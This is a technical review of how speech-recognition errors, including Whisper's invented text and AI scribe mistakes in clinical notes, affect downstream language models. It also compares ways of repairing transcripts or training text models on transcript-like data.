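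The effect on published WERs is small but can change a ranking. About 3% of the VoxPopuli reference is wrong, so a model that transcribed the speech perfectly would still have a WER of about 3%. Reproducing 18–30% of those errors lowers a model's WER by about 0.5 to 0.9 points, compared with at most 0.3 points for the other five models. This difference could account for much of the gap between the two groups, which starts at 0.7 points. The difference is far too small to explain why recognisers with a WER of 6% on parliamentary speeches can have a WER of 27% or more on real support calls.

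A recogniser that copies a benchmark's errors is not necessarily poor at other speech. Cohere's model is one of the six, yet a Cohere recogniser had the lowest error rate of the three on the Saudi calls. The cause of the copying is unclear. About 40% of the speakers in VoxPopuli's test set also appear in its public training set, but the six models copied no more errors for those speakers than for others. They may have learned from the training set to omit courtesies, without having seen the test clips. Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* introduces the private test recordings that the leaderboard had already added in May 2026.

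### Invented text

Speech recognisers sometimes write whole sentences that nobody said, an error researchers call hallucination. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran OpenAI's Whisper service on 13,140 short segments of interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. One speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". Whisper changed "pick" to "take" and added an invented recipe, including instructions to combine softened butter in a large mixing bowl.

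The researchers transcribed every segment twice, in April and May 2023, and looked for long passages that differed between the two runs. They found invented text in 1.4% of the transcripts. This is probably an undercount, since the method misses any invention that appeared both times. They judged 38% of the inventions harmful because they described violence, included false names, relationships or illnesses, or imitated an authority such as a newscaster. Some ended with "Thank you for watching!", probably because Whisper was trained on online videos.

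Invented text is hard for a downstream model to detect because it is fluent and often fits the topic. It also has little effect on word error rate (WER). The segments averaged 12 to 16 words, so an invented sentence of similar length in 1.4% of them would add about 1.4 percentage points.

In December 2023, Koenecke and colleagues reran the 187 audio segments for which OpenAI's Whisper had produced invented text, and 12 still produced it. Services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI produced none on the same segments, and the researchers concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. But they had chosen those segments because Whisper failed on them, and other recognisers may fail on different recordings.

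*Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) tested speech recognisers on recordings of noise without speech, for which the correct transcript is empty. Qwen3-ASR and ByteDance's Seed-ASR each produced text for 25.2% of the files, and FunASR did so for 29.3%.

How often Whisper large-v3 writes text for clips without speech depends heavily on the recordings. It did so for 40.3% of the clips in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025), according to a summary in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026). Aparin, Popov and colleagues measured 86.9% for the same model on another set of such clips in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026). These are worst cases, and products that filter out silence before transcription should avoid many of these errors.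 The errors matter most for calls with long holds and for microphones left running in an empty room.

### Errors traced into clinical notes

Some of the clearest reports of recognition errors reaching a later model's output come from AI scribes, which record and transcribe a consultation, then use an LLM to draft a note for the clinician to check and sign. Meijer and de Jong (2026), in *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, describe using one at a hospital in Amsterdam. It turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into "plantenzorg", Dutch for "plant care", and the heart drug nebivolol into "patient rapporteert geen lol", or "patient reports no fun". In the second case, the recogniser probably mistranscribed the drug's name, and the LLM then wrote the result up as something the patient had said.

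Other users describe similar errors in interviews. In *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, clinicians report misspelled chemotherapy drugs and link such errors to accents and unclear audio. They also found statements attributed to the wrong person, including a note that listed a spouse's transplant history as the patient's. The words in that note could all have been transcribed correctly, because the error came from the system losing track of who was speaking.

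These reports probably overrepresent absurd errors, because clinicians notice and remember them. Clinicians can more easily miss a plausible error and sign the note. In a controlled experiment reported in *A Paired Acoustic Stress Test for Ambient Clinical Scribes* (2026), noise changed pain "for the last two hours" to "for the last two days". The altered sentence still reads naturally, but it makes the pain seem less urgent.

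Larger audits count errors in notes without showing which stage caused them. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations, none with a real patient. AI models searched the 565 resulting notes for errors, and other AI reviewers tried to refute each one. At least one error remained unrefuted in 31.3% of the notes. Clinicians who checked samples upheld 32 of 33 unrefuted errors.

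Some errors look like mishearings. The skin cream Cetraben became cetirizine, an antihistamine. When a patient's name was inaudible, one scribe called the patient "Gemzar", a chemotherapy brand. Other errors clearly arose when the scribe wrote the note, such as physical examinations recorded for telephone consultations.

One of the three products received written transcripts and had errors in 21.3% of its notes, so a scribe can produce many errors without any speech recognition. The other two received replayed audio and had errors in 40.4% and 42.3% of their notes. Recognition errors may explain part of that difference, but the products also differ in how they write notes. The standard of review also affects the results. With a more lenient instruction, the AI reviewers accepted 79.0% of a sample of suspected errors instead of 9.3%, and the products' acceptance rates became much closer.

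*Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compares six scribes for primary care and rates their transcripts and notes as good or excellent. One of the two products with excellent transcripts had excellent notes, as did two of the four with good transcripts. Excellent notes were therefore equally common in both groups, but six products and two grades are too few to rule out a link between transcript and note quality. Most of the transcript errors were repeated or missing words that did not change the content, and an LLM can easily ignore such errors.

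Public audits have similar limits. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reports that evaluators found inaccurate notes from most of the AI scribes the province had approved. A press report, *Your doctor's AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds*, states that of 20 scribes, nine invented information, 12 recorded something incorrectly and 17 missed details about mental health. The errors included wrong drug names, but the counts do not separate mishearing from bad summarising. Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) reports a consultant's objection that the tests took place several years ago and that newer systems are better.

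An investigator needs the recording, the transcript and the note to trace an error in the note to the recogniser, but the Amsterdam hospital's system deletes recordings after a week. Even with all three, a fair test would require giving the same LLM a correct transcript and comparing the two notes. A working clinic has little reason to do this. *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* lists the relation between recognition accuracy and errors in notes as a question for future research.

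Companies hold most of the recordings and choose which results to publish. Fox and colleagues found that none of the vendor evaluations they cite fully described its methods. One vendor reported invented content in 31% of its AI notes and in 20% of physicians' notes for the same visits. An error count without a human comparison can therefore make an AI scribe look worse, relative to physicians, than it is.

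### Differences between speakers

Recognition accuracy varies between groups of speakers. In a 2020 study cited by Koenecke and colleagues, Koenecke and a different team found that commercial speech-to-text services did worse for speakers of African American English. *Earnings-22* (Del Rio, Ha and colleagues, 2022) compared four commercial recognisers on 119 hours of English earnings calls from companies around the world. It found that accuracy varied with the country of origin, and that certain features of speech caused more errors in some accents than in others.

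Tests that leave out conversation may miss part of the difference. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) left about nine hours of conversation out of its main analysis because they lacked the necessary annotation, and used about four hours of other speech instead. The paper says the features it studied are probably more frequent in conversation.

Whisper invented text more often for people with aphasia, in 1.7% of segments against 1.2% for people without it. The gap remained when the researchers compared people of similar age, education and background (1.8% against 1.1%). They suspected that pauses were a cause, since 41% of the time in the aphasia recordings contained no speech, compared with 15% in the others. Within each group, however, the segments with invented text had only slightly more silence than the rest, so pauses may be only part of the explanation.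 The study found no clear difference between African American and white speakers, but with only 27 African American participants it could easily have missed one.

None of these results shows that a text model using the transcripts served one group worse, because the harm from recognition errors depends on the task. As a rough estimate from the noise experiments, if a text model loses 0.5–2% of its accuracy per point of WER, the 8.6-point gap between Australian and Singaporean speakers in role-played service calls would lower its accuracy for the Singaporean speakers by a further 4–17%. Controlled tests have found differences in the same direction. In the search experiment, for example, non-native speakers' questions retrieved far fewer answers. However, these tests do not measure how often this happens in real services.

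Patients who need an interpreter can be at a disadvantage even if the recogniser makes no mistakes. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two commercial scribes on simulated consultations in which interpreters made 20 errors, such as leaving out a patient's remark about poor hearing. Ten of the errors were in interpreting the patient and ten in interpreting the clinician. One scribe's notes repeated eight of the patient errors and three of the clinician errors, and the other's repeated all ten and two. The scribes probably repeated fewer of the clinician errors because the clinician spoke English and they could use the original words, whereas they depended on the interpreter for what the patient said.

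## Trials of repairing the transcript

An organisation that cannot change its recogniser or its text model can still repair the text that passes between them. Some repair programs change only the form of a transcript, by restoring punctuation and capitals or deleting disfluencies. Others try to replace wrong words. Researchers usually score a repair by comparing the repaired text with a reference transcript. Few also measure performance on the task that the text is for, although a repair can improve one score without improving the other.

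### Restoring punctuation and capitals

A punctuation program usually reads the transcript and gives each word a label that says what to change. *Speakerly* (2023), which describes a voice-based writing assistant, uses five labels: add a comma, add a full stop, add a question mark, capitalise the word, or leave it alone. For "is the train from boston late", the correct labels are:

| Word | is | the | train | from | boston | late |
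|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | capitalise | no change | no change | no change | capitalise | add question mark |

Applying the capitalization and punctuation labels gives "Is the train from Boston late?" A name at the end of a sentence needs both a capital and a full stop, so a program that allows only one label per word needs either combined labels or a second pass. A truecaser can work the same way, with labels for capitals only.

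A program given only the words has to guess some labels. For example, it lacks the pause that would show which meaning of "no more calls today" the speaker intended.

These repairs can greatly help a later task if the text model depends on capitals. Truecasing recovered most of the entity score that Mayhew and colleagues' model had lost on lowercase news. *Improving Vietnamese Named Entity Recognition from Speech* (2020) applies the idea to recogniser output, restoring capitals and punctuation before the text goes to an entity model. In *Automatic punctuation restoration with BERT models* (2021), Nagy, Bial and Ács cite earlier work in which marking clause boundaries also helped translation, sentiment analysis and information extraction.

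The tests by Favre and colleagues suggested that the most accurate punctuation is not always the most useful, so a buyer who compares punctuation programs only by accuracy could choose the wrong one.

Many recognisers now punctuate their own output, so a separate punctuation program is most useful with those that don't. *Mark My Words* warns that punctuation errors around false starts harm translation and summarising. That is a reason to delete disfluencies before adding punctuation, as *Speakerly* does.

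### Deleting disfluencies

A self-correction has up to three parts. In "Show me flights from Boston on uh from Denver on Monday", the speaker abandons "from Boston on", says "uh", and then gives the correction, "from Denver on". A tagger labels each word as fluent or disfluent, and a second step deletes the disfluent words, leaving "Show me flights from Denver on Monday". *Auxiliary Sequence Labeling Tasks for Disfluency Detection* (2020) counts only the abandoned words as disfluent, while other systems also count fillers and phrases such as "you know".

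Deleting abandoned words can remove information that readers need to understand the rest of the sentence. If a caller says "Ask Dr Smith, no, her assistant", the tidied version is "Ask her assistant", and a reader can no longer tell whose assistant to ask.

#### How much fluent speech the deletion removes

*DRES* (Teleki, Janjur and colleagues, 2025) tested LLMs on accurate Switchboard transcripts and compared them with earlier taggers. In the table, precision is the percentage of deleted words that were disfluent, and recall is the percentage of disfluent words that the system deleted.

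| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier parser built on BERT | 92.5 | 97.2 | 94.8 |
| GPT-4o, short segments, five examples | 88.1 | 81.6 | 84.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini, short segments, no examples | 75.6 | 70.5 | 72.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini after training on the task | 96.6 | 93.1 | 94.8 |
| o4-mini, whole transcripts | 24.4–41.4 | 92.7–98.1 | 38.7–55.8 |

F1 scores understate the damage done by low precision. In one test, a Llama model deleted practically every word and had a precision of 18%, so about 18% of the words in these transcripts must be disfluent. By that estimate, GPT-4o deleted only about 2% of the fluent words, while the reasoning model o4-mini deleted nearly 30% of them at its best and about two thirds at its worst. A text model given o4-mini's output would therefore be missing much of the fluent speech as well as the hesitations.

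OpenAI has since replaced all of its models in the table, so the scores are weak evidence of how its current models perform. The specialised systems were still much better than a general LLM working from instructions. Training GPT-4o-mini on the task closed the gap but made it worse at other things. Its accuracy on arithmetic problems fell from 87% to 81%, and from 86% to 51% when the scoring also required the exact answer format.

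#### Which disfluencies are worth deleting

GPT-4o-mini removed about 84% of the abandoned words from short segments, but only 62–65% of interjections such as "uh". The fillers it missed may not matter for translation. In *The Role of Disfluencies in Speech Translation*, Züfle, Teleki and colleagues (2026) started with 80 Switchboard utterances stripped of disfluencies and put back one kind at a time. Llama, Tower, Gemini and ChatGPT then translated each version into eight languages. Fillers and phrases such as "you know" had no measurable effect on the quality score, but false starts and self-corrections lowered it by about 3 to 4 points.

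The size of that drop is uncertain because the score came from COMET-Kiwi, a program that judges a translation by comparing it with the source sentence and was trained mostly on fluent text. It may have given some translations lower scores because the English source was confusing. But the finding about fillers agrees with the experiment by Hu and colleagues, where deleting fillers from conversational questions did not improve the answers.

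Deleting disfluencies can also change how the speaker comes across. Züfle and colleagues asked 18 people to name the emotions in the same 80 utterances and rate their strength from 0 to 5. Each person judged a given utterance only once, as a recording, a full transcript or a cleaned transcript. When readers named sadness or fear, they rated it stronger on average in the cleaned transcript than in the full one, by 0.29 points for sadness and 0.21 for fear. The researchers conclude that removing disfluencies amplifies negative emotion, but the share of labels that were negative was lower for the cleaned transcript (34%) than for the full one (39%). Readers of the cleaned transcript also agreed with one another more often, perhaps because hesitations leave the speaker's mood open to interpretation.

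#### Rewriting instead of deleting

An LLM can remove disfluent words and rewrite the sentence so that it stays grammatical. Kumar, Gain and Ekbal (2026), in *Mind the Pause*, built such a system for Hindi, Bengali and Marathi. A tagger first marks the disfluent words, and a 3-billion-parameter LLM then writes a fluent version. Training penalizes the LLM for writing any of the marked words. The LLM needs to do more than follow the tags, because on real interviews the tagger labelled every word correctly in only 33% of Bengali sentences, 50% of Marathi and 63% of Hindi.

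The researchers scored the results with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human version. On the real interviews, their best system scored 91.1 in Hindi, 75.9 in Bengali and 84.4 in Marathi. GPT-4o, with two examples and no extra training, scored 87.2, 79.6 and 86.9. The researchers emphasise that their system beat GPT-4o in four of six comparisons, but three of those four used written sentences with artificial disfluencies. On real speech, GPT-4o did better in Bengali and Marathi.

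Some of the weaker systems changed the meaning or broke the grammar. One dropped "but" from the start of a Hindi remark about the difficulty of leading a double life, which removed the contrast with what came before. Another kept the broken-off beginning of the Marathi word for "instruction" and deleted the complete word. The human ratings would not reliably reflect such errors. The paper describes the ratings as covering both fluency and meaning, but raters were instructed to judge only fluency and ignore whether the meaning was accurate.

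Kumar and colleagues also measured how much disfluencies harm later tasks. Two small LLMs answered questions about disfluent sentences and about human-cleaned versions of them, and native speakers rated the answers from 1 to 5. The cleaned versions raised the average rating by 0.4 to 0.7 points. In translation, they raised BLEU by 2.0 to 4.7 points. Kumar and colleagues state that their system's corrections recover most of these losses, but neither test used the system's output. The gains show roughly how much a perfect repair could help these models.

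Direct evidence from a later task is less encouraging. T5 performed worse on Gupta and colleagues' self-corrected questions, and deleting the disfluencies recovered little of the loss.

### Correcting words with a language model

The simplest form of error correction is to ask an LLM to fix the mistakes in the recogniser's transcript. The LLM has to work out which words are wrong from the text alone.

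An LLM has more information for repairing a transcript if it receives a ranked list of alternatives. A recogniser can keep many candidate transcripts and rank them by probability. Suppose a speaker says "the train from Boston", but the recogniser ranks "the train to Austin" first and the correct transcript third. The LLM can see from the differences which words are doubtful, and the third candidate contains the right ones. The LLM can either pick one candidate or write a new transcript that combines several. In their survey *Non-Intrusive Automatic Speech Recognition Refinement*, Peyghan, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025) call re-ranking the candidates "rescoring" and writing a new transcript "correction". They rate the robustness of rescoring as medium to high and that of correction as low to medium.

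*HyPoradise* (2023) provides training data for this kind of correction. Each item pairs the correct transcript with the five most probable ones from a speech recogniser, either Whisper or WavLM. The collection has more than 332,000 pairs, according to *Listen Again and Choose the Right Answer* (2024), and its sources include news read aloud, noisy recordings and African American English.

#### Recognition errors in dysarthric speech

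Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Dysarthric Speech Recognition*, measured both WER and performance on later tasks. They adapted a recogniser to dysarthric speech, which is imprecise and hard to recognise. Several LLMs then corrected 2,647 test transcripts using the recogniser's top five candidates for each. Separate models identified the intent and slots in each transcript. The last three columns of the table cover only the 1,567 transcripts that had errors before correction.

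| Corrector | WER on transcripts that were already correct | WER | Intent accuracy | Slot F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 22.0% | 82.5% | 52.2 |
| Qwen2-7B, instructions only | 0.5% | 21.7% | 82.6% | 52.7 |
| Llama-2-7B trained on HyPoradise | 5.1% | 24.3% | 83.3% | 53.5 |
| Qwen2-7B trained on dysarthric speech | 0.3% | 18.8% | 85.5% | 57.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B trained on dysarthric speech | 0.5% | 18.9% | 84.9% | 59.8 |

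The corrector trained on HyPoradise raised the WER, but intent accuracy and slot F1 also rose slightly. The WER rose partly because the corrector expanded contractions, such as "don't" to "do not", which counts as an error but does not change the meaning. It made such changes in 37.1% of the correct transcripts that it altered. The gain in intent accuracy is about 13 transcripts and could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the higher WER harmed performance on the tasks.

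Training on transcripts of dysarthric speech improved every measure, but the corrector with the lowest WER still did not have the highest slot F1. The "correct" intents and slots came from running the same models on the reference transcripts. The intent and slot scores therefore measure how closely a model's answers on the corrected transcripts match its answers on the reference transcripts, whether or not those answers were right.

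In the same study, the list helped more when the model could also edit. After training, Qwen2-7B lowered the WER on the faulty transcripts from 22.0% to 21.4% when it could edit only the top candidate, to 21.3% when it could only choose from the list, and to 18.8% when it could do both. An LLM given only one transcript may detect an unlikely phrase, but it has little evidence of what the speaker said instead.

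Correction can fail even when the LLM has several candidate transcripts to work from. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Correct Errors in Low-Resource ASR?* (2026) gave Qwen3 five candidates for each sentence of read West Frisian, a minority language of the Netherlands. The recogniser's first choices had a WER of 13.5%. Qwen3's corrections had a WER of 13.8–14.4%, depending on how many examples the prompt included. When Qwen3 only had to choose a candidate, the WER was 14.7%. Qwen3 has probably seen little Frisian, and a corrector needs to know which sentences are likely in the language.

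#### Overcorrection

*Fewer Hallucinations, More Verification* (2025) describes LLMs that overcorrect by writing grammatical, plausible text that departs from the transcript or adds content absent from the audio. To address this, its system first checks whether the transcript contains errors, then breaks the correction into smaller steps, and finally verifies the result.

The first check matters because many transcripts need no correction. In the dysarthria study, 41% were already right, so a corrector could only leave them unchanged or make them worse. As recognisers improve, the share of correct transcripts grows and the possible benefit of correction shrinks.

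Overcorrection can also hide an error that was easy to see. When a recogniser writes "good monkey" for "Gurmukhi", a reader may notice the error and check the recording. If a corrector changed the phrase to "good morning", the transcript would contain little sign of the error for a reader or a text model to detect.

### Spoken questions about code

Transcribed questions about code are hard to repair because a missing symbol can change what a name refers to. In *Lost in Transcription*, Havare, Mittal and colleagues (2026) took 4,500 English questions about Python, Java and PHP code. GPT-4o-mini translated them into Hindi, Gujarati, Tamil and Bengali but kept the code terms in English, as Indian students often do. A speech synthesiser read the English questions and the translations aloud. Whisper transcribed the English speech, and a recogniser built for Indian languages transcribed the rest.

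The recognisers often wrote code terms as ordinary words. "ASCII" became "ask key", "async" became "a sink", and the function name "getUserInfo" could become "get your info". They also replaced symbols with words. When the voice read the variable "order_id" as "order underscore I D", the Hindi transcript had the word "underscore" in Hindi script. In an English question, "#include" became "cache include".

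The repair module passes each transcript to GPT-4o-mini without a list of alternatives. It prompts the model to restore code terms and misheard technical words, turn spoken symbols back into characters, and separate code from ordinary language. The table shows the WER before and after repair for three of the eight question sets.

| Questions | Hindi | Gujarati | Tamil | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
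| CodeSearchNet, Python | 44.0% → 30.7% | 43.0% → 38.6% | 46.0% → 56.6% | 64.8% → 41.9% |
| CodeSearchNet, Java | 44.7% → 23.8% | 47.6% → 37.7% | 65.6% → 52.3% | 44.0% → 39.6% |
| CodeQA, Python | 61.4% → 13.5% | 55.8% → 19.4% | 68.4% → 43.6% | 65.4% → 49.1% |

Havare and colleagues report consistent gains across all languages, but the Tamil results contradict this. Repair raised the Tamil word error rate on the first set in the table and on both sets of PHP questions, where it rose from 50.2% to 68.1% and from 39.3% to 57.4%.

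WER may be a poor measure of the Tamil transcripts' quality. The researchers also calculated a phoneme error rate, which applies the same formula to speech sounds instead of words. When they used Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead of GPT-4o-mini to repair 100 questions, the Tamil versions had a WER of 48.5% but a phoneme error rate of only 10.8%. Most of the text therefore sounded right when read aloud, so many of the word errors must have been differences in spelling or in where one word ends and the next begins. Whether these differences matter depends on the model that processes the text.

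The researchers measured the effect on a later task by using the English questions to search for the matching piece of code. The reciprocal rank in the last column is higher when the right code is nearer the top of the search results.

| Question | Right code in top five | Right code in top ten | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed | 92% | 94% | 87.2% |
| Transcribed | 87% | 88% | 81.6% |
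| Transcribed and repaired | 90% | 92% | 83.8% |

Repairing the transcripts recovered 3 of the 5 points lost in the top-five score and 4 of the 6 lost in the top-ten score. It recovered only about two fifths of the loss in reciprocal rank, so the right code was often on the list but lower down than for a typed question. The search test did not cover the Indian languages, where the transcripts had far more errors to repair. It also used a synthetic voice, and real students' speech would probably cause different errors.

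### Why repair restores form better than words

Replacing the word "underscore" in a transcript with the symbol, or "twenty twenty" with "2020", adds no information, but it makes the transcript easier for the next model to use if that model was trained on text written that way.

Fixing a wrong word is different because the corrector has to guess the right one. In the "did"/"didn't" example, the best corrector would change nothing, because the transcribed word is usually right and nothing else in the transcript shows when it is wrong.

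A guess at the original words can be good when the surrounding words leave few possibilities. One of the English questions about code concerned a "double free", and its transcript ended with "real lock open close parentheses". A "double free" is a memory error in the programming language C, which has a memory function called "realloc" that sounds much like "real lock". The context and the sound both suggest "realloc()", which the original question contained.

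Context seldom provides enough information to correct the names of people and places. For example, if "The train from Boston is leaving on time" is transcribed as "The train to Austin is leading again", an LLM could easily change "leading" to "leaving", since trains leave. That would cut the WER from 62.5% to 50% and make the sentence look more reliable, but the transcript would still have the wrong city and omit whether the train was on time. A user who asked about either would get no better answer than before.

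A separate repair step should help weaker or more specialised text models most, because a model that has as much knowledge as the corrector can make the same guesses about misrecognised words while doing its own task. However, a strong model won't necessarily make those guesses, even when prompted. When Jung and Choi warned four LLMs that a question might contain recognition errors, only one did better.

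Some details are missing from the audio as well. Havare and colleagues gave three LLMs the transcript of a question that contained the term "Filesystem ID". Gemma wrote "FILE_SYSTEM_ID", Qwen wrote "FILESYSTEM ID" and GPT-4o-mini wrote "fileSystemId". People do not pronounce capitals, so even a perfect recogniser could not have determined which form was right. A repair program with access to the student's code could look up which name exists, and one with access to a patient's prescriptions could check the name of a drug in the same way.

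## Trials of training models on transcript-like text

Developers can also train the text model on text that resembles transcripts, instead of changing the transcripts themselves. This can help the model handle the unfamiliar form of transcripts, but it can't recover information lost in transcription. It may also make the model less accurate on clean text, or prepare it for one recogniser's mistakes but not another's.

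### Ways of making the training text

Real transcripts with human labels are the most direct source of training data, but labelling is slow and many recordings are confidential. Most trials instead alter clean text that already has labels. The table shows five methods applied to one sentence.

| Method | Training sentence |
|---|---|
| None | The train from Boston is leaving on time. |
| Remove capitals and punctuation | the train from boston is leaving on time |
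| Insert disfluencies | the train from uh from boston is is leaving on time |
| Swap similar-sounding words | the train from austin is leaving on thyme |
| Synthetic speech, then a recogniser | The train from Boston is leading on time. |
| Ask an LLM for a noisy version | uh the train from bosting is leaving on time |

The first method, which Mayhew and colleagues used for mixed-case training, keeps every word, so the labels stay correct. Inserting disfluencies is also fairly unlikely to make the labels wrong. Simple rules can generate them, as in the self-corrected questions Gupta and colleagues used to train T5.

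A program needs data on which words a recogniser confuses to swap words realistically. *Data Augmentation for Training Dialog Models Robust to Speech Recognition Errors* (2020) uses a confusion matrix, a table of how often a recogniser mistakes one item for another. *Are cascade dialogue state tracking models speaking out of turn* (2023) applies the idea to single characters. Its program inserts, deletes or replaces characters only in details such as names, at rates taken from the mistakes of Whisper's smallest version.

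The fourth method repeats the steps of back-transcription but uses the results for training instead of testing. Hu and colleagues warn that synthetic speech is so clear that a recogniser transcribes it almost perfectly, which leaves few errors to learn from. Developers can add background noise to the audio to produce more errors.

An LLM can imitate recognition errors without audio, but it needs instructions on how many to make. In *MEDSAGE*, Binici, Kashyap and colleagues (2024) used a program to measure how often a recogniser substituted, inserted and deleted words, and then to mark words in clean dialogues at the same rates. They instructed the LLM to replace words in curly brackets with similar-sounding ones and to insert a word wherever another tag appeared. The program deleted words itself. One example in the prompt turned "took a Tylenol" into "shook tie-and-all".

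Any method that changes words can make a label wrong. If "Austin" replaces "Boston" and the label still gives Boston as the departure city, the model learns to answer "Boston" for callers who said "Austin". Changing the label to Austin avoids this, but the model doesn't learn to recover the original city.

### Training on real conversations

Pasad, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Use of External Data for Spoken Named Entity Recognition*, measured how much a small set of labelled transcripts can help, using the same European Parliament speeches as Shon and colleagues. A DeBERTa model trained on OntoNotes had an entity F1 of 60 on human transcripts. Further training on labelled transcripts of 15 hours of other speeches raised it to 86, and training on those transcripts alone gave the same score. The 26-point gain probably came from learning the speeches' vocabulary and labelling as well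 as the form of the transcripts.

The retrained model scored an F1 of only 72 on recogniser output. The researchers tried to raise this by training the text model on its own labels for extra transcripts. F1 rose to 72.3 with 100 hours' worth of text but fell to 70.8 with 500 hours' worth. Training the recogniser on 500 more hours of transcribed speech raised F1 to 77.7 with the text model unchanged. Most of the shortfall that remained after retraining therefore seems to have come from information lost in recognition.

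In *Audio De-identification*, Cohn, Laish and colleagues (2019) added recogniser output to the training data for a system that finds and silences names, ages, places and other personal details in recorded conversations. Google's recogniser transcribes the audio, a neural network marks the details, and a third program finds the matching moments in the recording.

To make the extra training data, the researchers ran the recogniser on conversations that already had labelled human transcripts. They matched the recogniser's output to the human transcripts word by word and copied the labels to the output. They made three more copies of each transcript, one in lower case, one in capitals and one with each word capitalised. The table shows F1 on other conversations from Switchboard and a similar collection. For recordings, a word counts as silenced if the system removed at least 40% of it.

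| Training text | Human transcripts | Recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Written medical notes | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| Human transcripts of conversations | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| The same, with changed capitals added | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| The same, with recogniser output added | 0.90 | 0.51 |

The two additions raised F1 on recordings by 0.10 without lowering it on accurate transcripts. The system was still far less reliable on recordings, where the recogniser got about 40% of words wrong. In a sample of 336 missed details, the recogniser caused 45% of the misses and the entity model 50%, so better training could still have prevented some of them. The same recogniser produced the training and test transcripts, so the trial does not show whether the gain would carry over to a different recogniser.

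#### A large model that teaches a small one

Even with enough labelled calls, a company may find the best model too slow to use. *An Effective, Performant Named Entity Recognition System* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes how the telephone company Dialpad dealt with this. Its product shows support agents information about people, products, organisations and places while the customer is still talking. The model had to respond within 200 milliseconds on ordinary processors, and its input had no punctuation and only some capitals.

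The team trained LUKE, a model with about 483 million parameters, on 16,124 labelled utterances from business calls. They used spaCy to pick out 483,766 more utterances that probably contained names, and labelled them with LUKE. They then trained DistilBERT, a model one seventh the size, on LUKE's labels (a method called distillation) and afterwards on the human labels.

| Model | F1 | Time per request |
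|---|---|---|
| LUKE, human labels | 86.1 | 2,980 ms |
| DistilBERT, human labels | 83.1 | 40 ms |
| DistilBERT, LUKE's labels and then human labels | 85.3 | 40 ms |

Distillation recovered 2.2 of the 3 points that the small model had lost, with no extra human labelling. The spaCy step may have limited the gain, because spaCy can miss names in transcripts, and the extra data would then contain few of the names that are hardest to find. Fu and colleagues did not test a model that had not been trained on calls, so how much that training helped is unknown.

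### Invented errors in dialogue systems

*Keyword-Aware ASR Error Augmentation for Robust Dialogue State Tracking* (Lee, Im and colleagues, 2024) compares several ways of making training data for the same task. Its model, T5-base, tracks details such as the hotel or train station a user has asked for. The LLM method used GPT-3.5 to add general recognition errors to an utterance and then more errors to its keywords, so that "Ashby is my destination" became "Ashy's my desity". Back-translation, another method, translates a sentence into another language and back, which rewords it without imitating speech.

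| Added training text | Names it changed | Accuracy on names, weaker recogniser | Accuracy on names, stronger recogniser |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 45.8% | 52.1% |
| Synthetic speech, then a recogniser | 39% | 46.3% | 52.0% |
| Back-translation | 73% | 49.2% | 54.8% |
| LLM, general errors only | 69% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| LLM, general and keyword errors | 95% | 51.1% | 55.9% |

Synthetic speech hardly helped, which fits the warning that it produces too few recognition errors. Back-translation helped much more, although its changes sound nothing like those errors. The variety of the added sentences may therefore matter as much as their realism.

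General errors alone produced 4.9 of the 5.4 points gained with the weaker recogniser, although Lee and colleagues credit the improvement mainly to the keyword errors. Adding keyword errors mattered more on a stricter score that requires every detail to be right, where it contributed 1.1 of the 2.5 points gained. It also made the model more likely to report details that the user had not mentioned. The same training data helped with both recognisers, which suggests that the benefit is not specific to one of them. The trial has no scores for typed conversations.

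### Training for an unfamiliar recogniser

Jung, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a text model on one recogniser's errors helps it handle another's, in *Interventional Speech Noise Injection for ASR Generalizable Spoken Language Understanding*. An earlier program, NoisyGen, learns from a recogniser's transcripts which words the recogniser gets wrong and what it writes instead. If that recogniser always gets "time" right, NoisyGen will seldom alter the word, and the text model will be unprepared for a recogniser that writes "thyme".

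Jung and colleagues made two changes. First, their program chooses the words to alter at random, replacing P(error | word), which depends on the recogniser, with a constant P(error) that is the same for every word. They set this constant at 0.15 for the sentence-understanding tasks that Feng and colleagues recorded. Second, the program favours replacements that sound like the original word, because all recognisers tend to confuse similar sounds.

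The error-generating programs were trained on output from Mozilla's DeepSpeech, while a different recogniser transcribed the test recordings. For comparison, one version of NoisyGen was trained on output from the test recogniser. The table shows BERT's accuracy. The transcript column averages three tasks at three noise levels, and the other columns show accuracy on clean text.

| BERT's training text | Transcripts | Clean: does the passage answer the question? | Clean: does one statement follow from another? | Clean: is the review positive? |
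|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written text | 69.0 | 90.0 | 78.6 | 93.5 |
| NoisyGen, other recogniser | 69.9 | 86.0 | 60.7 | 92.9 |
| NoisyGen, test recogniser | 73.8 | 88.7 | 60.7 | 92.9 |
| New method, other recogniser | 74.3 | 86.0 | 60.7 | 91.6 |

NoisyGen gained 4.8 points when trained on errors from the recogniser used in the test, but only 0.9 when trained on another recogniser's errors. The new method gained 5.3 points without training on the test recogniser's errors, so training on a broader range of errors can help more with an unfamiliar recogniser than training on one recogniser's errors.

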